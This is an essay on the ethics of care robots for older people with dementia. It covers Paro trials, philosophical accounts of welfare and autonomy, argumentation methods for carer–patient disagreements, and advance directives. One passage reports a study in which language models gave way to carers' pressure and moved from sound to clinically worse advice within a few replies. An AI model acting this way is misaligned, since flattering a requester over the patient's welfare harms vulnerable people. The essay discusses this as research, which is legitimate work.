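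Still, there are good reasons to expect mood to improve more. Three sessions of 15 minutes take up less than 1% of a person's waking hours in a week. A camera running during the session records the pleasure, while a questionnaire covers the person's life in general. Quality-of-life scales also include much that a seal can't change, such as Anna's memory, her health and her daughter's visits. On the QoL-AD, Paro might raise her scores for mood and for doing things for fun by one point each, but that 2-point rise in her total would be less than the 3 points that Römhild and colleagues thought would matter.

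In the trial by Inoue and colleagues, the clearest benefit went to the staff. The researchers put Paro on a table in the common rooms of Japanese group homes for an hour at a time, either once or three times a week for a month. Among the 85 residents, symptoms such as agitation and apathy did not improve significantly more with three weekly sessions than with one. But the burden that care workers reported fell by 3.3 points more with three sessions, on a scale from 0 to 60. The evidence is weak because every group had Paro, the pandemic ended the trial early, and the workers who rated the burden presumably knew how often Paro was used. Paro's developer co-authored the paper but took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

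### A happy home with nobody in it

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks robots could fail old people even if they made them happy. Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, imagines a windowless nursing home where machines lift, wash and feed the residents. Screens show famous gardens, doctors and relatives appear by video, and the residents chat and laugh with robot companions. The visitor who describes the home is the first outsider to set foot in it for five years. Sparrow allows that these residents might be happier than people in a real home with overworked staff, and still calls the place a dystopia. The argument has four steps:

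1. A person's welfare depends on more than happiness. Some things are good for people whether or not they notice them.
2. Recognition and respect are two of these goods.
3. Both consist in relationships between human beings, so robots cannot supply them.
4. People cared for entirely by robots therefore lack both, and are worse off for it even if they are happy.

Sparrow uses "recognition" to mean social relations that acknowledge someone as a particular person and a valued member of a community, as when a nurse greets Anna by name and asks after her roses. He uses "respect" to mean that other people give a person's aims the same weight as anyone else's, as when a home lets Anna vote on what to do with the courtyard. A machine could produce the nurse's greeting, but in Sparrow's view it has no inner life and shares none of the vulnerability that such relationships depend on. Someone who thinks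 a machine could one day have an inner life may doubt the third step of the argument, though Paro is hardly a reason to doubt it.

The conclusion that the home is a bad place to live also requires a premise about how much recognition and respect matter. Residents might lose both but gain many cheerful hours, and Sparrow does not say how to weigh the loss against the gain.

An ordinary care home with Paro on a table is also very different from this building. Sparrow replies that economic pressure pushes care homes in that direction. A person could have met any need that a robot meets, and care providers who must cut costs will probably not spend the savings on more human contact. Moyle and colleagues warn that Paro should not replace staff time, and Kim and Jeon conclude that robots should add to human care, but managers with budgets to meet do not have to follow either recommendation.

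### The experience machine

The first step of Sparrow's argument relies on an intuition that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would have reasons not to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them.

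The machine could give Anna a garden where her hands never ache and her daughter is always about to bring out the tea. If she considers the offer carefully and turns it down, even though she accepts that she would be happier inside, then she cares about something besides how her days feel.

A hedonist can reply that Anna's refusal proves little about what is good for her. She may distrust the machine or be attached to the life she has. Philosophers have tested this by reversing the question. Would she unplug if she learned that she had been in the machine all along and knew nothing about her real life? Someone who would refuse both to enter and to leave may care more about keeping the life she has than about whether it is real.

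Even if Anna's refusal counts against hedonism, it doesn't establish an objective list theory. She may turn the machine down because she wants real roses, which a preference theorist can easily explain. Sparrow's separate objections to preference theories are that someone may want only a large collection of bottle tops, and that a depressed person may want their life's projects to collapse. Sparrow also doubts that considered preferences solve the problem, because it is hard to judge whether a desire is reasonable without judging whether its object is worth having. But a robot's designer can judge how Anna reached a preference without judging its object. If she still wanted bottle tops on reflection, a preference theorist would accept that.

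The experience machine is a fairer test of Sparrow's nursing home than of Paro. The machine replaces a person's whole life, whereas someone who strokes the robot seal for fifteen minutes may also have visitors that afternoon.

### Comfort, choice and careless carers

Suppose Anna's dementia is now severe, and she lives in a care home where she is frightened most afternoons. She can no longer garden, follow a film or plan a day. Comfort may be most of the good anyone can still do for her, and it would be harsh to withhold Paro because it can't give her recognition. Sparrow holds that people with severe dementia are better off with recognition and respect even if they are unaware of them. That is hard to prove, but nurses can still give her both, for example by using her name and knocking before they come in. Comfort therefore justifies giving her Paro when she is frightened and nobody is free,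 but not running the home without nurses.

People can understand what Paro is and still like it. If Anna says she knows it's a machine but enjoys having something warm on her lap, she is no more deluded than someone who cries at a film. Sparrow accepts that people may reasonably prefer robots for some purposes, such as being bathed without embarrassment, but doubts that choice settles the matter. Old people can choose only from what is on offer, and if a society spends its money on robots instead of carers' wages, they may have to choose between a robot and no help. They will probably learn to be content with the robot. This objection is stronger against a government's spending plans than against Anna's use of Paro.

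Human care often lacks respect too. A tired carer who talks over Anna's head while washing her gives her neither recognition nor respect, and a machine at least can't despise her. Sparrow replies that people widely see such failures by carers as moral failings. That is true, and it gives Anna or her daughter somebody to complain about, but it doesn't make her bath any better. A fair comparison should set the robot against the care she would really get. If that care is poor, Sparrow's argument supports hiring and paying carers better at least as strongly as it supports keeping robots out.

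### Autonomy above safety and company

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, begin with what the user decides instead of what is good for her. They wrote for a European project that adapted Care-O-bot, a wheeled helper that fetches and carries, for frail people who live at home and can make their own decisions. They name six values that such a robot should promote:

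- autonomy, or setting one's own goals and choosing how to pursue them
- independence, or acting on those choices without needing other people's permission or help
- enablement, or having the means to do so
- safety
- privacy
- social connectedness

When these conflict, autonomy normally takes priority. If someone would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, the robot should let her get up, and she should be able to switch off its reminders about the frame. Sorell and Draper argue that a middle-aged person may take such risks, and that being old is no reason to lose that freedom. Autonomy also takes priority over company, so a person may choose whom to see, or to see nobody. But they think a robot should refuse to drop its user off a balcony even if she asks, because it can't tell whether her decision is competent.

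This ranking suits Anna in April, when she has thought about the icy path and accepts the risk. It is less definite than it seems, because what counts as "minor harm" changes with age. Sorell and Draper concede that a fall that is minor at 45 may not be minor at 90, but they want the threshold for interfering to stay high. They also allow a robot to refuse to do what its user could reasonably do for herself, although they suggest agreeing on this when the robot arrives. They do not extend the ranking to people with dementia, who are Paro's main users.

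They also explain that Paro can offer "presence" without recognition. A thing has presence when a person near it no longer feels alone, as with a child's worn-out cuddly toy. They suspect that a simple robot like Paro, combined with regular video calls, might relieve loneliness more than an expensive humanoid would.

Sparrow's position is closer to Sorell and Draper's than it first appears. Sparrow notes that people who honour someone's choice of a robot show her respect, even though the robot can't. By the same reasoning, staff show Anna respect when they take the seal away after she pushes it aside, but not when they put it back on her lap because it keeps her quiet.

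### Whether Paro deceives people

A person with dementia may believe that Paro is alive. Sparrow argues that it is ethically problematic to design machines that encourage such delusions. Sorell and Draper list deception and infantilisation among the concerns in the literature but do not settle them.

Paro's design can mislead people even if nobody lies to them. Staff in the trial by Inoue and colleagues announced "PARO is here" and invited residents to play with it, words that are true of both a toy and an animal. But Paro's makers chose the fur, the blinking and the cries because they resemble an animal's. People with good memories can enjoy the pretence, while someone who can't keep in mind that it is one may come to believe that Paro is a real animal.

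How much Anna's belief about Paro matters depends on what she believes and how it affects her. If she thinks she is holding a real seal and smiles, she loses little. If she worries all night that nobody has fed it, or grieves when staff put it away to charge, the belief has harmed her. Staff can watch for this distress and tell her the truth when she asks, but correcting her every time she calls Paro a good boy would not help anyone.

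It is more serious if Anna mistakenly believes that somebody loves her, because that belief can replace the recognition that Sparrow cares about. Paro can hardly create such a belief in any detail, but a talking robot can, by telling her that it missed her. Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer's* (2026) reports that French hospitals and care homes are now testing conversational robots. If Anna stops asking for her daughter because she believes the robot is her daughter, her mood may be excellent. A designer could prevent some of this by forbidding the robot to claim feelings or pose as a person she knows, even when doing so would calm her.

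### What each view would ask of Anna's robot

Suppose the care home wants a robot that decides when to offer Anna comfort. Each view gives it different instructions.

| View | Maximise | Limit | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasant feeling over all her remaining days | Distress when the comfort stops | False beliefs that never hurt her |
| Considered preferences | What she would choose with the facts and time to think | Comfort based on illusions she would reject | Pleasures she knowingly enjoys, however silly |
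| Sparrow's objective goods | Nothing that stands in for recognition or respect | Time with the robot that replaces time with people | Friendship and the other relationships that need a person |
| Sorell and Draper's ranking, while she can decide for herself | Her ability to set and pursue her own goals | Serious threats to life or health | Small risks, and whom she chooses to see |

None of these views supports a reward for every minute Anna spends stroking a seal or every smile a camera detects. Even a hedonist would want to know how she feels during the other 99% of her week. When Anna is frightened in the afternoons, a seal that staff offer and she can refuse is probably acceptable under all four views, as long as she would not have hated the idea. Whether her earlier or her present wishes should decide that is a separate dispute.

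They differ most over a robot that could keep Anna cheerful all day. A hedonist would have to welcome it if the cheerfulness lasted, and Sorell and Draper would have let her choose it while she could still decide. Sparrow would object even then. A designer who takes that objection seriously should not reward the robot for the hours Anna spends with people, since it might then push her into company she doesn't want. The care home should protect that time instead. Before Paro arrives, the manager could record how much time staff and visitors spend with her each week, and schedule more if it later falls, however contented she looks.

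## When the carer and the care-receiver want different things

If a care home gives Anna more time with its staff, they have more chances to disagree with her. A nurse may want her to go to therapy, repeat a test or use a walking frame when she would rather not. A robot that works for both of them needs a way to decide what to do when they disagree.

### What a Swiss nursing home wanted from a robot

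Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, interviewed people in one Swiss nursing home about a planned robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments and walk them there. The interviewees were five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. For each step of the robot's job, they first answered open questions, then picked the three most important values from 14 cards and explained their choice.

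| Group | What they stressed |
|---|---|
| Residents | A say in which of the robot's services they use, attention to their mood, confidential conversations |
| Carers | Safety, alerts when something goes wrong, efficiency |
| Therapists | Support for residents who feel dizzy on the way, encouragement that suits each person, efficiency |
| Relatives | Reassurance for the resident, a polite kind of authority, no access to family information |

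Every group said that a resident may refuse therapy, but all except the residents wanted the robot to try to change the resident's mind first. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice, and doubted that a robot could tell when two more sentences would help.

The conflict between autonomy and safety was harder to settle. Some residents wanted to walk back from therapy alone, one of them to avoid burdening the robot. A carer replied that safety comes first, because some residents can't judge the danger and staff then have to search for them. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should negotiate, accept the resident's decision and then tell the staff. This would probably work for someone who just wants a quiet walk, but not for someone who wants to be left alone, because a nurse would come to meet them.

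Only carers and therapists brought up efficiency, but this is weak evidence that they and residents want different things. They mainly wanted the robot to look up appointments in the calendar by itself, which takes nothing away from residents. Carers also wanted the robot to be calm and unhurried with residents. Residents, for their part, had little reason to think about how staff give a robot its tasks.

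Counting how often people mentioned each value in such interviews would be a poor way to set a robot's weights. Competence came up most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety, with autonomy well down the list. Zhong and Schmiedel explain that autonomy came up mostly in discussions of refusals, whereas safety mattered at every step. Counting would therefore give autonomy a low weight, even though everyone thought it should take priority when a resident says no. It would also give the 13 staff more influence than the five residents.

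The people who provide care don't all agree with one another either. Zhong and Schmiedel cite a study about a robot that films an old person in the bathroom to detect falls. Medical staff thought the robot should stop when the person asked, while carers considered the filming necessary.

### How a robot can weigh reasons

Most research on adapting robots to people assumes a single user. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for robots to handle disagreements between a carer and a care-receiver. The robot assesses older people's frailty with a questionnaire and tests of balance and walking. If a test goes wrong, the carer may want to repeat it to get an accurate result, but the older person may be tired or in a hurry.

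The method, gradual argumentation, weighs the reasons for each option in five steps:

1. The robot collects arguments. Civit and colleagues drew up a list with health professionals and care-receivers, and before the session each person selects the arguments they agree with. The robot adds its own observations, such as a loss of balance. The two options, "repeat" and "don't repeat", also count as arguments.
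2. Each argument gets a starting strength between 0 and 1. The options start equal, at 0.5.
3. Links between the arguments show which ones support or attack which others.
4. A formula updates every strength, beginning with the arguments furthest from the options.
5. The robot chooses the stronger option. If they tie, it can ask the people for more information.

For the update, the robot first adds up the strengths of an argument's supporters and subtracts those of its attackers. Call the result E and the starting strength b. The final strength is then

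b + (1 − b) × E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive

b − b × E² / (1 + E²) if E is zero or negative

Support thus pushes an argument towards 1 and attack pushes it towards 0.

Suppose Anna's balance test goes wrong. Her nurse wants to repeat it for two reasons: the robot may have measured her wrongly, and people should get a second chance. Anna says she feels unwell. She also reported severe tiredness in the questionnaire, which supports what she says. All the arguments start at 0.5. The support raises "I feel unwell" to

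0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.6

For "repeat", E is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4, so its final strength is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.16 / 1.16 ≈ 0.57

For "don't repeat", E is −0.4 and the strength is about 0.43. The robot decides to repeat the test. More arguments can change this decision:

| Argument added | Total for repeating | Total against | Strength of "repeat" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.57 | Repeat |
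| Anna says she doesn't feel safe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | Tie |
| The robot notes that she lost her balance | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.37 | Don't repeat |

"I don't feel safe" adds only 0.4 to the total because Anna didn't report very bad physical health in the questionnaire, which Civit and colleagues count against the statement. But healthy people can feel unsafe. The loss of balance adds 0.6 because it supports a separate argument that Anna may fall.

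The method needs no training data, and anyone can trace a decision back to the reasons behind it. It can also respond at once to a change, as it does here when Anna loses her balance. But the first row is troubling, because a person who can make her own decisions may refuse a test, however many good reasons her nurse has. The robot can reasonably use the calculation to decide whether to offer the test again, but not whether Anna has to take it.

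### Who sets the weights

Civit and colleagues tested the method by switching the arguments on and off in every possible combination, with every starting strength at 0.5, and counting the decisions. They did not test it on patients.

| Disagreement | Combinations | Repeat | Don't repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the patient wants to repeat | 128 | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| – without the arguments about falling | 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
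| Only the carer wants to repeat | 262,144 | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |
| – without the arguments about falling | 8,192 | 39.2% | 49.5% | 11.3% |

The robot usually sides with the carer in the first disagreement and with the patient in the second, because the risk of falling counts against repeating the test in both. Without that risk, the decisions are much more balanced.

These percentages don't predict what would happen in a clinic. Any one of four warning signs activates the argument about falling. Each sign is present in half of the combinations, so at least one is present in 15 out of 16, but real patients may show these signs far less often. Some combinations are also impossible, such as those in which a patient both has and has not reported very bad health.

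The robot's decision depends heavily on the starting strength given to each reason. In one of the paper's examples, the patient wants to repeat a test to get an accurate result, with a strength of 0.7. The carer doesn't, because too many other patients are waiting, with a strength of 0.9. "Repeat" gets 0.48 and "don't repeat" 0.52, so the robot moves on. Later some patients cancel, the carer lowers the 0.9 to 0.6, and the robot decides to repeat the test. With one reason on each side, the robot always follows the stronger one, so it would not have repeated the test if the carer had been too busy to lower the number, or had left it high because they wanted to go home.

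The number of reasons each person gives also affects the result. In Anna's case, even if "I feel unwell" had the maximum strength of 1, it would only tie with her nurse's two reasons at 0.5 each. A nurse who does these tests every day can probably think of more reasons than a tired woman with a failing memory. Civit and colleagues suggest a safeguard that detects users who manipulate the result, but someone who is good at arguing would have the same advantage.

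Whoever draws the links also has a lot of influence. When Civit and colleagues measured how much each link contributed, those attached directly to an option changed its strength by 0.11 to 0.15, while most of the others changed it by about 0.01. One of the weaker links comes from the argument that someone is available to watch for falls. Suppose Anna wants to repeat the test, her nurse is too busy, and Anna has just lost her balance. With every starting strength at 0.5, "repeat" gets 0.37. If a physiotherapist offers to stand beside her, it rises to only 0.40, although most people would think the offer largely answers the worry about falling.

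Civit and colleagues also tried starting strengths from 0 to 1 for the argument about falling. In the disagreement where the patient wants to repeat, a high enough value made the robot refuse whenever it detected a risk. They acknowledge a similar danger in giving more weight to carers' arguments about health. Carers may know more, but the robot could routinely put carers' preferences above the care-receiver's autonomy.

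### From rankings to weights

In *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026) let a person rank the arguments and say where one matters much more than the next, because few people could say whether their tiredness deserves a strength of 0.6 or 0.8. A program then turns the ranking and the gaps into a starting strength for each argument. In their example, a robot feeds someone who can't eat without help and must choose between a slow and a fast pace. Eating fast carries a small risk of choking but leaves more time with a visiting niece. With equal starting strengths, the robot chooses fast by 0.505 to 0.5. If the person ranks safety first, relaxation second and enjoyment last, it chooses slow by 0.54 to 0.45.

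The researchers then generated 30,000 random rankings and settings and compared three common formulas for updating the strengths. The ranking mattered most, but two formulas gave different speeds in 2% to 19% of cases, depending on the pair and the settings. Some people's meals would therefore depend on the choice of formula, which they are unlikely to know about.

A ranking also can't show how strongly one person feels compared with another. If Anna and her nurse each ranked their own arguments and the program used the same range of strengths for both, their top arguments would start out equally strong, even if Anna was exhausted and the nurse only mildly preferred a cleaner record. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison, and it affects any method that adds up different people's preferences. Voting avoids the problem, but a vote between two people who disagree always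 ends in a tie.

Another solution is to decide in advance who has the final say on what. Anna could decide what happens to her body, and the nurse could decide how to divide the nurse's own time. If Anna refuses to repeat a test, the robot stops. If she wants to repeat it and the nurse is busy, the robot books another time. The robot then has to weigh the strength of their preferences only in matters that belong to both of them, such as when it should vacuum the room. But many decisions are hard to assign. For example, Anna's walk back from therapy is mainly her concern, but it also affects the nurses if she gets lost and three of them have to look for her.

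Civit (2026), in *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, plans to let people challenge the robot's decisions in ordinary language and correct the weights it has given their arguments. Civit also plans user studies, which could show whether people accept a decision that goes against them once they have seen the reasons.

### Preferences that people form together

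Real disagreements often end with an option that neither person had in mind at first. Bilau, Baru and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Together*, observed this at a workshop on adapting kitchen cabinets. Six people with cognitive impairment or worries about their memory took part, four of them with their spouses. They built designs from 21 options, such as different doors and lighting, and explained their choices.

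The spouses spoke for their partners but also had needs of their own, because they used the kitchen too. Clutter was the main kitchen problem for four of the six people with memory problems, while three of the four spouses had trouble with high shelves. Several couples talked their disagreements through, and Bilau and colleagues conclude that people can form a preference together rather than each starting with one. The researchers chose the liveliest discussions to analyse, so it's unclear how common this is. Participants rarely chose open shelves, although Bilau had found in earlier research that these help people with cognitive impairment find things faster.

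The frailty robot can only choose whether to repeat the test, but Anna and her nurse might quickly agree to have a cup of tea and try again afterwards. A robot that suggested a break, or just gave them time to talk, would often do better than one that calculated whose preference should prevail.

### Carers who teach the robot

Carers also influence robots long before any disagreement, by giving them information about residents. Stegner, Senft and Mutlu, in *Factors that Affect Personalization of Robots for Older Adults*, draw on two field studies in a senior living facility. In the first, they followed carers through their shifts and asked them to design a robot helper. The carers needed a way to tell the robot what they knew about each resident. Without that information, a robot could bring ordinary water to someone who needs thickened drinks and make them choke. In the second, residents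 designed tasks for a robot, such as fetching a newspaper. Their preferences changed with their mood and health and as they got used to the robot, so a carer's description of a resident can go out of date.

Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, go further, wanting carers to teach robots new skills. They have designed a study at Georgia Tech but have not yet reported results. Nurses, doctors, therapists, relatives and friends of older people will guide a pair of robot arms through household tasks in a home laboratory, and the robot will learn the movements. None of them will have a background in robotics or computer science.

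One group of carers will make three visits, beginning with a session of training videos and practice. The other group will skip that session. On the later visits, all the carers will get feedback from a language model on how they have divided a task into skills. As they teach, they can also watch the robot try what it has learned, either for real or in augmented reality. On the last visit, they will invent their own tasks. Each carer will work through 66 tasks in the first group and 48 in the second.

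One study suggests the training could help. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, trained novices to give demonstrations that robots can learn from more easily. Two months later, robots taught by trained people still had higher success rates than robots taught by untrained people, by 24 percentage points when avoiding obstacles and 39 points when handling unfamiliar fruit. Only 20 people took part, and they were not carers.

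Moorman and colleagues will measure how much of each task the robot completes, how well carers predict its performance, and how carers rate its usability, their trust in it and their workload. They don't plan to ask older people whether they want the task done the way the robot does it. Suppose Anna's daughter teaches the robot to serve lukewarm tea in a half-full plastic beaker so that the tea can't scald anyone. The robot could do this perfectly and get full marks on these measures even if Anna misses drinking hot tea from a china cup.

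### Carers who choose the content

The robot that Zhao and colleagues tested with 11 people with dementia already depends on carers for its content. Carers can use a website to upload photographs and stories and to answer questions about what matters to the person, what they like doing, and how to make washing and dressing comfortable. GPT-4o uses these answers in its conversations. In the trial, the person with dementia or their carer supplied the photographs, and the person then chose which one to talk about.

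This is a sensible division of work, since someone who can't recall the name of a wedding guest can still choose the wedding picture. But the person can only choose from the photographs in the system. If Anna's daughter leaves out the one of Anna's husband because it makes her mother cry, Anna can't choose it, and nothing in the system will show that she might have wanted to. The trial also excluded anyone without a carer willing to take part, and a robot that relies on relatives in this way would be least useful to people who have none.

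People with dementia and their carers rated the robot separately, on scales from 1 to 5. The people with dementia rated the quality of the interaction 4.5 on average, while carers rated their emotional engagement 3.7. The two groups answered different questions, so the gap may not be a real disagreement. Carers also asked for more control over the robot through the website.

### What to learn from a carer

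The case for listening to carers is strong. Anna's nurse may have noticed that she gets dizzy after her evening tablet, and her daughter may remember what Anna said in April about risking a fall to go into the garden. When Anna moves from her house to a care home, her daughter may be the only person who knows both places. A robot that ignored these people would make avoidable mistakes and tire Anna with questions.

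But carers also get tired, worry and run out of time, and an AI system can easily treat their problems as evidence about what is best for the patient. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 invented cases based on clinical guidelines. One AI model played a doctor or vet, and another played someone asking on behalf of an older parent, a child or an animal. In some conversations, this person pushed for a clinically worse option.

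Among cases in which a model had first given good advice in response to a neutral question, the pressure raised the share that turned into bad advice within five replies by 10 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 gave bad advice in 7% of these cases in its first reply and in 70% by the fifth. Arguments about what was manageable were the most effective at producing bad advice. When the carer added practical difficulties to the request, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad advice rose from 34% to 65%.

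Mishra and colleagues tested models on 112 cases about older people in which either the patient or an adult child asked for the worse option. Overall, the request had about the same effect whoever made it. The models also often failed to ask carers what the patient wanted. A robot built on such a model might therefore let Anna's daughter accept a health risk on Anna's behalf as readily as Anna could accept one for herself.

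The evidence has limits. Language models wrote the cases, played the carers and judged the replies, although two medical trainees who checked 60 conversations also found more bad advice under pressure. "Worse" means worse by clinical guidelines, which patients sometimes have good reasons not to follow. A practical difficulty can also be real. If nobody can take Anna for a walk twice a day, a plan that requires it will fail.

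A carer's excess caution is harder to detect than a carer's pursuit of convenience, because it looks like good care. A daughter who would blame herself for a fall has a reason to keep Anna indoors that is unrelated to what Anna wants. If the robot learns from the daughter's corrections, it will treat every "don't let her go out" as information about Anna.

A designer could reduce this risk by storing facts about the care-receiver, facts about the carer, and opinions separately. If Anna gets dizzy after taking her tablet, the robot should use that fact even if she has forgotten it. The nurse's full waiting room may justify postponing a test, but the robot shouldn't conclude that Anna is better off without one. Anna can overrule the opinion that she shouldn't be gardening at her age, for as long as she can make that decision herself. The system by Civit and colleagues already records who gave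 each argument. If it also recorded the kind of argument, the robot could tell Anna that it skipped the test because the nurse was busy, and ask whether she would like to do it tomorrow.

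## Dementia: earlier, present and predicted wishes

Anna can overrule other people's opinions about her life only while she can make the decision herself. Once dementia takes that ability away, someone else has to decide for her, and her robot will act on that person's view of what she wants or on its own estimate. In April she said she would rather risk a fall than give up the garden. If she later asks to stay indoors, the robot could follow her earlier wish or her current one. Philosophers have argued about this choice for decades. In 2024 a group of ethicists proposed a language model that would predict what someone like Anna would have chosen, and anyone who builds it has to take a position in that argument.

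### Margo's two sets of wishes

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described in a journal. She read mysteries, though her place in the book jumped around, and painted the same picture day after day. She seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin imagines that years earlier Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If she now caught pneumonia, antibiotics would probably cure it.

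Dworkin would honour the document. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, by the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, herself a party to the dispute, explains his argument. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as Margo's pleasure in her painting. Critical interests concern making what one values a reality. If a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, it makes sense to look after it for his sake even after he dies. Margo thought that a life with dementia would degrade her, so on this view sparing her that life still benefits her, although she has forgotten why she wanted it. Unlike Sparrow's objective goods, critical interests come from the person's own values. *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* uses golf to illustrate the difference between experiential and critical interests. Someone who doesn't enjoy golf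 isn't making a mistake, but people whose critical interests go unmet are worse off.

Dworkin also gives the earlier Margo authority because only she could act from "genuine preference or character or conviction or a sense of self". The earlier self has this authority only once the person has lost that ability in every part of life. If Anna can't follow a discussion of her diuretic but still knows what she wants to plant and why, Dworkin's argument doesn't yet apply to her.

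Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replies that a decision made now can affect only the present and the future, so it should serve the woman who is ill now. In 1986 she also argued that dementia can change someone's psychology so much that a new individual replaces the earlier one, and that the earlier individual has no right to govern the new one. But that argument would also leave it unclear why the new individual should own Anna's house. Dresser's more practical response to Dworkin, from 1995, is that many people take life a day at a time and care less than he thinks about giving it a coherent shape, and that people who sign such documents may know little about living with dementia. Unlike someone who signs at 60 and can change her mind at 65, Margo can no longer reconsider.

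Jaworska agrees with Dworkin that values matter more than passing pleasures, but argues that many people with dementia still have values. The ability Dworkin describes combines holding a conviction with acting on it, and someone with moderate Alzheimer's may still believe in helping others but be too confused to do so. Jaworska thinks carers should help such a person act on her remaining values, which take priority over her earlier ones. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that as long as someone can make choices and so control what happens to her, those choices deserve protection whether or not they reflect her values.

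### A vegetarian reaches for ham

Suppose Anna was a strict vegetarian for fifty years because she thought it wrong to kill animals for food. She now has advanced dementia. At lunch in her care home, she takes a ham sandwich from her neighbour's plate and eats it with obvious pleasure. The robot that brings the trays must select what to offer her tomorrow.

| View | What the robot's designer has to know | What the robot should offer |
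|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Why she gave up meat, and whether she can still act on any conviction | Vegetarian food, if she gave up meat out of conviction and can no longer act on any |
| Dresser | Whether she enjoys ham, and whether it upsets her afterwards | Ham, if it makes her days better |
| Jaworska | Whether she still cares about animals | Vegetarian food if she does |
| Shiffrin | What she takes when both are in front of her | Whatever she takes |

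If Anna had avoided meat only because she disliked the taste, her vegetarianism would have been an experiential interest, and even Dworkin would let her eat the ham. Jaworska's view requires the most observation. Reaching for a sandwich is poor evidence that Anna has a new value, because she may not realise what is in it. If she still gets upset when someone mentions a slaughterhouse, she probably holds her old conviction but no longer connects ham with pigs. The robot could then help by telling her what the sandwich contains.

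If nothing of the conviction remains, it makes sense to compare the stakes on each side. Jaworska has argued that a strong present interest should outweigh a weak earlier one, and that a present interest in staying alive should outweigh even a fairly serious earlier one. Anna's case is the reverse, with the small pleasure of eating ham weighed against fifty years of conviction. If she likes cheese sandwiches just as much, the robot can bring those and satisfy nearly everyone. The conflict returns if she refuses everything but ham and loses weight, or if keeping the ham from her means taking it out of her hand. Margo's case is harder because no treatment would both respect her document and keep her alive.

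### What makes a preference considered

Anna's vegetarianism and her liking for ham are both preferences, so telling a robot to follow her preferences doesn't settle what she should eat. Her considered preferences are a better guide, and whoever records them can check four things.

The person should know the options and their possible consequences. Anna's statement in April counts for more if someone had told her that a broken hip could mean leaving her house. Documents like Margo's are weaker in this respect because nobody can experience dementia before deciding about it.

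The preference should also be reasonably stable. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of research in which about 30% of patients unpredictably changed their wishes for end-of-life care. If Anna gives the same answer on three different days, whether the question begins with the roses or the hip, the robot can rely on it more than on a single signature. But stability is not enough, because people can hold a mistaken belief for decades.

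Third, she should endorse the preference, meaning that she is content to have it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt popularised this idea with examples of addicts who want a drug but wish they didn't. Anna may skip her balance class because it bores her and be annoyed with herself that evening, but she stands by skipping her diuretic on gardening mornings. A log of her behaviour would record both refusals without showing which one she endorses.

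Finally, nobody should have pressured her into it. Pressure can be as mild as a daughter's worried look, or a robot repeating a question until she gives the answer it was designed to get.

All four checks are matters of degree, so a designer can abuse them by setting the standard high enough to dismiss anything Anna says. Few people's wishes about breakfast, or even about marriage, would pass a strict version of every check. It seems fairer to demand more as the stakes rise, and to ask no more of Anna than of a 40-year-old who takes the same risk.

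### When people stop wanting what they cannot have

Some preferences pass all four checks and still look suspect. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A preference is adaptive in this sense when someone stops wanting a thing because it is out of reach, without noticing that this is why. After six months indoors, Anna may say that gardens are a lot of bother. She knows what a garden is, she says the same thing every week, she is content to feel that way, and nobody has pressured her.

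Elster distinguishes this from deliberately adjusting one's aims. If Anna decides after a fall to let the flower beds go and grow herbs on the windowsill, she knows what she is giving up and why. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have used adaptive preferences to argue against judging people's lives by their satisfaction alone, since people who have long been poor or oppressed may be satisfied with very little. Sen's idea of capability is the basis for ICECAP-O.

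A carer can test for sour grapes by making the option available again. For example, someone could take Anna outside on a few mild mornings, with an arm to hold. If she starts deadheading the roses and asks to come again, her indifference came from being shut in. If she wants to go back to her chair each time, the carer should probably believe her, although the dementia itself may have dulled her interest. Outsiders also tend to distrust and overrule any contentment they wouldn't share. They would do better to reserve that suspicion for cases where someone has removed the option, especially if the robot removed it.

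### Best interests in English law

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can decide for themselves. Capacity depends on the decision and the moment, so Anna may have the capacity to choose her lunch but not to sell her house. She lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. Remembering the information for a short time can be enough. Before treating her as unable to decide, carers must take all practicable steps to help her do so. An unwise choice doesn't prove incapacity, so she may go out on an icy path if she understands that it is icy and what a fall could do.

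If she does lack capacity, whoever acts for her must act in her best interests, and section 4 of the Act sets out how to work these out. The decision-maker has to consider:

- her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity
- the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her
- anything else she would probably have taken into account

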